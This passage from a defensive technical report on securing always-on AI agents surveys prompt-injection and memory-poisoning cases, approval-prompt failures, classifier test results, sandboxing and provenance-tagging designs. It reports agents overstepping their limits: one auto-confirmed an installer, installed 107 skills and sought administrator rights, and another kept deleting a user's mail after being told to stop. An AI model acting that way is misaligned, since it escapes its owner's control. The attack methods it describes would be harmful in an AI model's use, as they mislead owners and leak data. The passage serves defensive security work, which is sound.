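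The objection is right that any system that reads outside text, saves notes without recording their origin and loads them later can carry an attack from one session to another. The remedies are largely the same too, so a company that labels the origin of memories in its chat product has already done much of the work of protecting its always-on one.

An always-on agent can take in a false claim without its user seeing the source. Zhang and colleagues compare two routes by which the same false post could reach a user. If the user asks a question and the agent searches for an answer, the claim is likely to arrive with a link, so the user can judge the source. If the agent absorbs the post during a background heartbeat run, the claim is already in memory when the user asks, and the agent repeats it as something it knows. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering. A chat assistant's user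 may also remember asking about a strange page and so know where to look when an answer turns out to be wrong, but the owner of an always-on agent has no memory of what it read in the background.

Continuous monitoring can also matter when the planted content takes effect. A false memory in a chat assistant does nothing until the user returns and asks a related question, but an always-on agent follows a changed checklist at its next wake-up. By the time the owner returns, the agent may have run a dozen times under the new instructions.

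The evidence for the second difference is mostly demonstrations. In the quantitative experiments, the owner was present for the later steps, asking for the health check, telling the agent to save its findings, or asking which software to install. All of Zhang and colleagues' posts arrived by heartbeat, so a direct test would add a group of agents that read the same post at their owner's request. Both groups would then get the same request to save. If they saved and repeated the claim equally often, background runs would matter only because the agent reads more and the owner notices less. If the heartbeat group did so more often, the missing context would also be part of the problem.

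### What the developer's agent can leave behind

The table lists what the developer's agent could write with its tools that would matter later.

| What the agent can write | What reads or runs it | When it takes effect | What shows where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for itself | The agent, in all three of its jobs | When a task resembles the note | Nothing, unless the memory system records it |
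| Its standing instructions and watch scripts | The agent and the software that wakes it | At the next timer or log line | The file's date, if someone checks |
| Project rule files | Every coding agent that opens the project, including other contributors' | At the start of their next session | A commit under the developer's name |
| Build and release files | GitHub's servers, with the project's keys | At the next push or scheduled release | A commit under the developer's name |
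| Downloaded packages kept for reuse | Later builds on the same computer | When a build needs the package | The package's checksum, if the build verifies it |
| Shell startup files and scheduled tasks | The developer's computer | When a terminal opens or the clock reaches the set time | Usually nothing |
| Comments and email | Contributors, customers and their agents | When they read the message | The developer's name, which is misleading |

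Several of these would be easy to miss because people don't think of them as the agent's memory. A list limited to the notes folder would leave out six of the seven rows. One example is the cache that Cline's triage and release jobs shared.

The inbox job shows how an entry in one row can lead to another. A stranger's email suggests a more reliable mirror for a library, and the agent saves this as a note while checking mail. Two weeks later a build fails. While repairing it, the same agent finds the note and changes the release file to use the mirror. Neither job needed access to both mail and code. GitHub's servers would run the changed release file for everybody who installs the library, and the repair log would show a sensible fix for a real failure, with the agent's own note as the reason.

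Keeping separate notes for each job would prevent that particular attack, but the agent could not use what it learned from the developer's mail when it repairs a build. The developer could instead keep one set of notes and have the software record the job, source and date with each entry. A person reviewing the release file could then trace the mirror back to an email from a stranger.

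## Decide which actions may run with nobody watching

The stranger's download mirror got into a release because the agent could change the release file on its own at night. The next step is to decide, before the agent runs, which actions it may complete alone.

A list of tools is too coarse for deciding which actions an agent may run unattended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a single connection to a ticket system may let an agent search tickets, change records, write to outsiders and administer the service, which all carry different risks. It suggests looking at the "maximum completed effect", the most serious result the agent can bring about before an independent check intervenes.

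### Sort the actions

One test for letting an action run unattended is whether the owner can undo it, which is possible only if they would find out in time. If an assistant files a message in the wrong folder while the user is present, the user moves it back. If an agent archives a bank's fraud warning at 2 a.m., the owner could move that back too, but they don't know the warning exists.

Whether an action may run with nobody watching depends partly on whether it reaches anyone outside the owner's systems, as mail, public posts, payments and software releases do. Reading can matter as well, because nobody can take back a secret once the agent has passed it on.

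One test is whether an action changes the agent itself, including its instructions, skills, scheduled jobs and permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs with coding agents. In the platform's approval setting, agents read logs and edit the user's project folders without asking, but they always ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. A stray write to a shell startup file or to the agent's own configuration could change what the agent may do next.

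Based on the answers, each action gets one of four treatments. The agent may run the action freely. It may prepare a draft and leave the last step to a person. It may hold the exact action until someone approves it, and then the software carries it out. Or it may be unable to take the action when nobody is there. For the developer's agent, the sorting could look like this:

| Action | Can the developer undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | Does it change the agent? | Treatment |
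|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an issue | Yes | Barely | No | Run freely |
| Rerun a failed test, or restore a dependency to its recorded version | Yes | No | No | Run freely, with no keys within reach |
| Post a comment | In part; GitHub has already emailed it to followers | Yes | No | Run freely if the run holds no private data; otherwise draft |
| Make any other code change | Yes, until a merge | Not until a merge | Only if it touches rule files | Draft |
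| Send an email | No | Yes | No | Draft |
| Archive or delete mail | Only if the developer misses it | No | No | Wait for approval |
| Install a package the project does not list | No; its code may have run | Possibly | Possibly | Wait for approval |
| Merge code, publish a release or spend money | Rarely in time | Yes | No | Never unattended |
| Change its own instructions, watches, schedule, skills or permissions | Only if someone notices | No | Yes | Never unattended |

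Saving a note also changes the agent, but an agent that can't take notes is of little use. The developer could let the agent write freely to notes that only one job reads, and treat as a draft anything that all three jobs read.

An agent can still be useful if it drafts messages and asks before sending them. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an always-present agent hears its owner promise a colleague a revised report by Friday. It remembers the promise, schedules the work and drafts the message, then waits for a break in the conversation to ask whether to send it.

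The last row of the table is strict because an agent can expand its own powers without any attacker. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tried to install a set of skills after exposure to routine, harmless content. When the installer asked for confirmation, the agent ran it again with an option that automatically answers yes, which installed 107 skills and overwrote the existing registry. The agent went on to a system-wide install and then tried to get administrator rights, all within about nine minutes. Nothing outside the model checked its shell commands, and the agent could answer the installer's confirmation prompt itself.

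A written instruction does not replace a check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

### Why approval prompts fail here

Approval prompts, which pause the software before it runs a command, worked best when the user had just asked for something. The user knew what the command was for and could refuse one that didn't fit the request.

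An always-on agent needs a rule for actions that require approval when nobody is there to give it. Claude Code's local scheduled tasks, which run on the owner's computer, stall until someone opens the session and responds. To avoid this, Anthropic advises owners to start a trial run and choose "always allow" at each prompt. Owners can revoke these approvals later, but until they do, the approvals also apply to later runs, including ones that start with a stranger's text. According to Anthropic's current documentation, runs started from a script instead refuse any call that needs approval unless the owner has approved it in advance or chosen another mode.

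The agent could instead save its requests for the morning, but people review long queues poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them more careless than usual, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

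Smaller studies found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, especially under deadline pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

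Better approval prompts help up to a point. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are fine, but the prompt doesn't show where the report's contents came from.

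Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like this one. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with a single statement of the combined consequence. The gap between the last two could be chance, but the improvement over the ordinary prompt is large. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement and 16 with the ordinary prompt, so reviewing 40 overnight requests would take 22 minutes instead of 11.

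An approval can also cover more than the person agreed to. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reviews 17 published security flaws of this kind. In 12, the product did more than the approval named or displayed. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after someone changed the script, setting or file it referred to. An always-on agent leaves more time for such changes, because weeks may pass between an approval and the run that uses it.

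Writing rules in advance doesn't solve the problem if most of the rules are "ask". Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had approved 133. An owner who fills the table above with "wait for approval" will probably do no better.

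People review larger units of work more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, against 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely requests for a better plan rather than safety objections, but they still show that somebody read the plan. This favours having people review drafts over having them approve each step, although they can become less careful with drafts too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% moved towards approving more, and they gave the code less scrutiny over time.

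Owners can test how well their approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers harmless but wrong proposals that are blocked before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve proposals without checking them, the agent has more autonomy than its setting indicates.

### What the products allow

According to Anthropic's documentation for routines, which it now calls cloud scheduled tasks, owners could not choose a permission mode, and Claude did not ask for approval during a run. Claude can use every tool in a connected service, including tools that write data, and its commits and Slack messages carry the owner's name. By default, Claude can reach only a list of common development sites, but connected services bypass that list. It can push code only to branches whose names start with "claude/", unless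 the owner lifts the restriction.

The branch rule is an easy way to turn a code change into a draft. It protects the main code, but if a push to any branch starts a build with access to the project's keys, altered build files on a side branch can still reach those keys. The developer should check whether pushes start such builds before relying on the rule.

Auto mode uses a second model, the classifier, to decide on actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic made it the default for most interactive Claude Code sessions in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only actions and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Everything else goes through a quick yes-or-no filter that tends to block, and any action it flags gets a slower second review. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic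 removes the agent's explanations because they could sway its decision, and the tool results because they could contain hostile text. A separate scan checks those results for injections.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks that didn't make clear how far the agent should go. Its figures are much worse than Anthropic's.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
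|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 tool calls by its staff | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases in which Claude went too far | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented data thefts | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research: attacks built to fool the classifier | 12%, then 7% after changes | – |
| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier reviewed |

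With only 52 cases, the 17% is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. More than a third of the actions in Ji and colleagues' test were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did review. They ran the test in April, before Anthropic's improvements, and deliberately chose harder cases than ordinary work provides.

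Those ambiguous cases may be closer to an always-on agent's situation than ordinary coding is. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. When an event starts a run, the owner's only instruction is a standing order, which may be as broad as "keep the build passing". The classifier also reads the project's instruction file, so a pull request that changes this file might give it text written by a stranger.

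Auto mode's fallback is also weaker overnight, when nobody is watching. An interactive session goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. According to Anthropic, an unattended run now skips the blocked action and keeps working, whereas the earlier design ended the process. An agent under an attacker's influence can therefore keep looking for a way around the blocks until morning, unless the owner has set up an alert for repeated blocks.

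The classifier also follows limits the user states in conversation, such as an order not to push. But it rereads them from the transcript at each check, so a limit can be lost when the software compresses a long session. When the owner needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces in every mode. The actions in the two "never unattended" rows belong in such rules. OpenAI likewise advises never relying only on a review model to prevent actions that must not happen automatically.

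OpenAI also puts a warning label on some optional network-related features, such as letting Codex reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, these features carry risks that the industry hasn't fully addressed, most often prompt injection, and they fall outside OpenAI's standard warranties. The label doesn't block anything, and it appears on the settings screen where a user turns the feature on. That's a sensible place to warn somebody who is about to use the feature, but an always-on agent may then run for months with it on.

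### The Rule of Two, source by source

Classifying actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations, such as a read that is harmless by itself followed by a permitted message. Meta's Agents Rule of Two addresses this by letting a session do at most two of three things: read outside text, access sensitive data or systems, and make changes or send messages. An agent that needs to do all three shouldn't run without supervision.

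Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message meant to make it steal private data. To prevent this, the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. For the developer's inbox job, the first option would miss an urgent message from a stranger, and the second is impossible because the inbox is the private data, so the remaining option is to restrict sending.

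The other jobs come out differently.

| Watched source | What the run gives up | What still works overnight | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Private data: no mailbox, and a key that can only label and comment | Labels, links to duplicates, public answers | Answers that draw on private mail; fixes pushed straight from an issue |
| Pull requests | Private data and all other keys | Review comments, and tests that need no password | Tests against paid or private services |
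| Build log | Sensitive access, including the key that pushes code | Diagnosis, and a tested patch in a throwaway copy | A main build that is working again before breakfast |
| Inbox | Outward action: no sending, filing or web requests | Plain-text alerts to the developer, and drafts | Replies sent at night; automatic filing |
| Project rule files | Outside text: the agent loads only versions the developer has merged | Everything the rules govern | Very little; a contributor's new rules wait for a merge |

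Under these limits, the issue and pull request jobs keep nearly all their value because most of what they need is public, but the build and inbox jobs lose the part that made it attractive to run an agent overnight. The table applies only if the jobs share no sessions or notes, since a shared notes file could carry a customer's address from the inbox job to a public comment.

### When a job needs all three

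One objection to Meta's rule is that the most useful agents need all three properties. Anthropic's example of a routine that answers alerts has all three, because it reads an alert that may quote a stranger, looks through private code and opens a pull request. Meta concedes that its rule fits background processes badly, because asking a person can be disruptive or ineffective there. If classifiers now spot danger better than people do, a rule that falls back on human supervision may prevent useful work and provide a worse safeguard.

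The test results behind this view are strong, but nearly all the resistance to injection came from the models rather than the permission checks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. With the permission checks off, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

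Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than a tired person clicking "OK", but still prefers agents that lack the data or tools to do harm. He imagines a trap much like 0DIN's, in which an agent follows a package's documentation and uses a malicious helper program to fetch model files before running the tests. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it.

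He worries about attacks that fool both layers for the same reason. If a model obeys 0.2% of hostile texts and the classifier independently misses 10% of the resulting actions, about one attempt in 5,000 gets through. But an instruction that looks like normal work makes both failures likely at once. Rehberger's attack on auto mode came a few weeks after the 720 failures, and Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it worked in three or four of five runs in each set-up. Those samples are tiny, but a few successes are enough to show that an attack exists.

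So the classifier can replace the approval queue well, but it doesn't justify giving an unattended agent all three properties. Where a job seems to need all three, the owner can often limit one instead of removing it. Suppose the developer wants people who report security flaws by email to get an answer at night. The agent reads mail from strangers and can see the whole inbox, so it shouldn't write the reply. But the developer can write one fixed acknowledgement, saying that they will reply in the morning, and ordinary code can send it only to the address the report came from, once per sender. The model decides only whether a message is a security report, so an attacker who fools it gets only the acknowledgement.

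## Separate what the agent reads from what it may do

The developer can apply limits like the fixed acknowledgement to the agent's other work. Some require changing settings, while others require rebuilding the software that carries out the tool calls.

### Give each event its own session

The easiest measure is to start a new session for every event. Anthropic does this for routines that start from GitHub, so two updates to the same pull request produce two independent sessions. In a shared session, hostile text in an issue the agent read in the morning could still affect a code review that evening. A secret that the agent read for one job would also be in its context while it answered a stranger in another.

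A fresh session loses useful context too. The run that reviews a pull request's second update has no record of the first run's conclusions unless it reads the comments, where strangers can also write. Isolation doesn't protect a run from the event that triggers it, either. A run triggered by a hostile issue can still use all its tools, so separate sessions help most when each job also has its own permissions.

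Runs that share memory or files are not isolated, even if they use separate sessions. Deng and colleagues planted an invented rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent later cited it to refuse harmless requests from its user. Claude Code's routines start each run from a new copy of the project, but the copy includes any rule files in the project. Anthropic also caches the result of the environment's setup script for later sessions. Cline's attacker probably moved from one job to another through a similar cache.

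### Clean the text before the model reads it

Software can delete text that a person would not see, such as HTML comments, zero-width characters and text styled to be invisible. This would have removed all the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, which counted only hidden text. This filtering has few drawbacks, provided it keeps any hidden comments that the project wrote for its own agents.

This cleaning doesn't remove visible text. The issue title that Khan wrote for Cline's agent was visible, and so is a false repair instruction in a build log. When an agent works overnight, an attacker gains little by hiding text, because nobody is looking at the page.

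A stronger kind of cleaning removes visible instructions as well. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to delete instructions to an AI system from a tool's output but leave those addressed to people. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, the model cut the attacks' success rate from 34.67% to 3.48% with GPT-4o, and from 4.95% to 0.74% with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

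Das and colleagues also tried a detector that halts the agent whenever it detects a suspected injection. No attack succeeded, but with GPT-4o the agent finished only 7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69% without the detector and 77% with the cleaning model. Halting is also a problem for an always-on agent because anyone who can write to a source it watches could stop it for the night by sending it a suspicious sentence.

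The cleaning method was tested on attacks that predate it. It also deliberately keeps instructions addressed to people, because ordinary email is full of them. A log line telling "the on-call engineer" to install a replacement library could therefore get through, and an agent doing that engineer's work may still act on it.

### Limit what a hijacked run can reach

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, and those the team could exploit typically had the same four problems. Unauthorised people could give the agent orders, its tools could run any code, nothing restricted its outgoing connections, and it could read passwords and keys in plain text.

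A sandbox contains the effects of code that the agent runs. A list of permitted commands is weaker than it looks. NVIDIA's team points out that an agent allowed to run a project's tests or install a package can effectively run anything, since the attacker may have written the test or the package. Removing the shell isn't enough either, because an agent that can write files can change one that another program will execute. The team therefore recommends that the operating system block all writes outside a folder from which nothing runs.

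Developers often keep secrets in environment variables, which are settings held in memory, so that no file contains them. That is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent with a shell can print them. Anthropic's routines let the owner supply keys as environment variables. NVIDIA advises keeping keys in a separate secrets manager, issuing a narrow, short-lived credential for each task, and revoking it when the task ends. For the developer's pull request job, a small program outside the sandbox could hold the GitHub key and post whatever review the agent writes. An attacker who hijacked the run could still post a bad review but could not steal the key.

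Blocking outgoing connections made the red team's work harder but did not stop it. The testers could not connect directly to the agent's machine, so they had to do everything by talking to the agent, which was slower and less reliable. Some agents began refusing requests, and the testers had to restart the conversation. They still extracted credentials by leading the agent in small steps to repeat them in the chat. An attacker could also extract credentials through an issue agent's public comments.

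An attacker can use any permitted route to send data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing mail, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. The default list of sites that routines may contact includes the large cloud providers, where an attacker can have an account. A shorter list is safer, but a build that needs a download from an unlisted site will fail until the owner adds the address.

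### Warnings and detectors against a patient attacker

Many developers rely on a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to distrust outside text, and sometimes add a second model to judge the result. NVIDIA's testers often got past such defences by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the agent.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested this kind of defence more systematically. They took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten guard against injection, and two mainly guard against users who want forbidden answers. The researchers designed attacks for each defence instead of replaying known ones. In one method, a language model wrote a hostile text, then repeatedly revised it based on a score for how well it worked. The attacks succeeded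 more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
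| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded against the first two defences as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

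Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look like attacks. One was a note claiming that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A detector strict enough to flag this note would also flag a lot of ordinary office mail.

These rates are for attackers with plenty of computing power. In the detector tests, they also saw the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger sending email would not. The models date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop crude attacks. Prompt Sandwiching helps an always-on agent less than an assistant, because the only request to repeat is a standing instruction as broad as "keep the build passing".

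*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar test of Progent, a defence outside the model in which ordinary code checks each tool call against a list of rules. The researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo three times. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then targeted the one part of Progent that depends on a language model, which writes the rules and can widen them after reading tool results. Their attack described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

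The gate held, but the attack was a single handwritten template, far weaker than the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the template's polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey it. The protection reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

No attack succeeded on the benchmark's calendar and email tasks, even without Progent, which is encouraging for agents with modest jobs. Narisetty and colleagues traced a typical case in which the agent only had to list the day's appointments. It read the injected instruction and continued listing them. The attacks worked on tasks in which the agent was already sending money or posting messages.

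### Tag every text with its source

Progent checks the name and details of a tool call but doesn't record where those details came from. Maloyan and Namiot designed a four-step gate to address that missing record.

1. **Tag.** When text arrives, the software that received it attaches a tag naming the channel, the sender and the device. The model cannot edit tags.
2. **Carry.** Anything made from tagged text inherits the tags. A summary of three emails carries the tags of all three, and so do a note based on the summary and a skill based on the note.
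3. **Collect.** Before an action with lasting or outside effects, the software gathers the tags of everything that has been in the model's context since the session began, and of everything the action refers to.
4. **Decide.** The action runs if every tag is on the owner's trusted list. Otherwise it needs the owner's approval.

The second step is a union of sets. For an item f made from inputs b₁ to bₙ:

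Tags(f) = Tags(b₁) ∪ Tags(b₂) ∪ … ∪ Tags(bₙ)

The decision rule for an action a, where T is the set of trusted tags, is:

The agent may take an action if and only if the action is of a listed kind, every input to it has a recorded source, and either the owner has approved it or all its tags are in T, the set of tags that don't require approval.

Anything the model writes counts as derived from everything in its context. Otherwise, an address from a stranger's email could pass as trusted once the model rephrased the email. The owner trusts particular people on particular devices, never a whole channel such as an inbox, which holds mail from both friends and strangers.

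The list covers actions whose effects reach outside the agent, outlast the session, or change something another party will read. These include sending messages, connecting to the network, writing files outside a scratch area, creating skills and changing the schedule. Reading the contact list is also listed, with a default limit of ten reads in 24 hours. The gate refuses any unlisted action that changes something.

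Each approval covers one exact action and can be used only once. The software computes a digest from the action's type, inputs, settings and target, and from the device. This digest is a short code that changes if any of those details change. The owner approves it from a separate device that the model cannot write to, and the approval expires. If the agent alters even one character of the target, the digest no longer matches and the gate blocks the action. This prevents an approval from staying valid after someone edits the script it referred to.

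In 19 of 20 trials, the model created the health-check job from the stranger's email despite a written warning. With the gate, the model could behave the same way, but the job would not start without an approval. The job derives from four items: the owner's request, the stored note, the model's tool call and the job's settings. The note still carries the email sender's tag, so the union of sources includes one the owner doesn't trust, and the gate refuses the job. Maloyan and Namiot wrapped part of the design around stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduling code, and it refused the attacker's job and accepted one that rested only on the owner's words.

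### What the guarantee assumes

Maloyan and Namiot state a soundness theorem and sketch its proof. If the installation meets seven conditions, the gate lets an action run only when every source behind it is trusted or a trusted owner has freshly approved that exact action.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Every read and write passes one of ten checkpoints | A skill calls the operating system directly, so a sandbox has to enclose it |
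| Honest tags | The receiving software tags each item from an authenticated sender, and the model can't alter the tag | The channel doesn't verify who sent a message |
| Known causes | The software can list everything that fed an action, and refuses if it can't | The gate stays safe, but work stops whenever a tool is opaque |
| Separate approval channel | Approvals arrive only over a hardware-protected channel that the model cannot use | Somebody takes over the owner's approval device |
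| Genuine approvals | The software verifies an unforgeable signature on each one | A thief copies the signing key |
| Single use | A permanent record shows which approvals the agent has used | Restoring an old backup erases part of the record |
| Sound digests | Two different actions never share a digest in practice | The software describes the same action in inconsistent ways |

Maloyan and Namiot checked that the code paths relevant to the first three exist in OpenClaw, but did not prove that there are no other paths. They state the last four as conditions and did not test them. Nobody has yet deployed the gate or measured how much ordinary work it blocks.

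The theorem covers where an action came from, not whether it is wise. A trusted colleague can be wrong, and the owner can approve a bad job after glancing at a long address. The gate also doesn't prevent harm done purely through words, a limit that Narisetty and colleagues find in this whole class of defence. For example, the inbox job can only send alerts to its owner. If a stranger's email causes it to classify an urgent message as not urgent, it sends no alert, and the gate has no action to block.

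### CaMeL, Fides and the missing user

Two designs from 2025 use the same idea, and both start from a trusted request. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, with no tools, extracts facts from outside text. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks that record before every tool call. Because the first model writes the program before either model reads the outside text, that text can't change the program. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% with no defence, and uses nearly three times as many tokens.

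*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system developed at Microsoft that plans one step at a time. Fides puts untrusted results in variables, and the planning model sees only the variables' names. The planner can ask a tool-less model a narrow question about a variable, such as whether a message is a complaint. It can also read the variable itself, which marks the whole context as untrusted and restricts what the agent may do next. With suitable rules, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

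Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks whose steps are the same whatever the data contains, such as forwarding today's sales report, from tasks whose steps depend on the data, such as completing whatever is on a to-do list. CaMeL can do the second kind only in a limited way because its plan is fixed. Fides can do more of them, but it can no longer act freely once it has opened the list.

Both designs assume that the user's message is trustworthy. An always-on agent works from a standing order instead, and the assumption can still hold because the owner wrote that too. For some jobs, a standing order suits these designs better than a live request. "Check the inbox every half hour and alert me if anything is urgent" takes the same steps each time, so the owner can write the plan once, test it and hard-code it. The steps for "Keep the build passing" depend on the contents of the log, so they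 are harder to plan in advance.

The assumption fails if the software puts the event's text where the user's words normally go, as Claude Code does with alerts sent to a routine and log lines from its Monitor tool. A defence that trusted everything in those positions would tag a stranger's words as the owner's. Narisetty and colleagues describe the same weakness when a user pastes in someone else's text, and they think every system they examined under-specifies how text gets its first tag. Adapting such a design to an always-on agent requires tagging the owner's order and the event separately.

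### Successors in 2026

Fides blocks actions that break its rules, but it does not give its planner those rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, Prudentia, which gives the planner the rules and the current tags so that it can look for a plan that needs no approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text before reading it. If a harmless email from an untrusted source lists ten chores, endorsing the email once replaces ten approvals.

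Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals each design needed on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model. They also counted the tasks each design completed without approval, which is the figure that matters when nobody is available to approve actions.

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tags and rules only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
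| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Even the best design could not finish two out of every five tasks on its own. The study also assumes that a person would spot and refuse any action an attacker had caused, but experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect this. One endorsement covers everything in the email, so one hostile chore among the ten would be approved with the rest.

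Other work extends the approach to groups of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection that an attacker places in a database and that spreads from one agent to another. Agents have to pass the tags along with the data, or the second agent will treat untrusted text as the first agent's work.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced Fides as an experimental, optional part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that triages GitHub issues. Each tool declares what it accepts. The tool that writes files will not run once the agent has read a stranger's issue, and the tool that posts public comments will not run once the agent has read anything private. A hostile issue could still cause the agent to read a file of passwords, but the agent could not then post them.

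This version trusts any tool its developer forgot to label, whereas Maloyan and Namiot's gate rejects any item without a source. The difference matters for an always-on agent because its owner may add a plugin months after setting the rules. Microsoft has asked users whether it should switch to the stricter default.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second trial, in GitHub's command-line coding assistant, where users have to switch the feature on and the rules cover only some tools. GitHub's connector for agents can now label text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as private. The system can also track who may read each item. Suppose Priya emails Alex unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, emails Alex a question. An agent that has read both emails may show its output only to people allowed to read both, which means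 only Alex. It therefore can't answer Marco without asking, even though nobody has attacked it.

### When everything carries a tag

Tags accumulate and don't expire on their own. Microsoft notes that once a stranger's issue enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the issue. In Maloyan and Namiot's design, compressing the conversation doesn't remove the tags, because the summary inherits them.

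For a request-response assistant, this is a nuisance that ends with the conversation. An always-on agent may run in a single session that never ends. If the first stranger's message arrives at five past midnight, everything the agent does for the rest of the day carries that stranger's tag, including work the owner asks for directly. An agent that takes 40 outward actions a day would ask for 40 approvals, nearly all for harmless work, and its owner would soon approve them without reading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that strict rules can also stop an agent from following outside documentation it legitimately needs.

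Running each event in a separate session solves much of this, because the tag disappears when the session ends. But if every session loads the same notes file, and one note came from a stranger, every session starts tagged. Each note therefore needs its own tag, and a session should load only the notes it needs.

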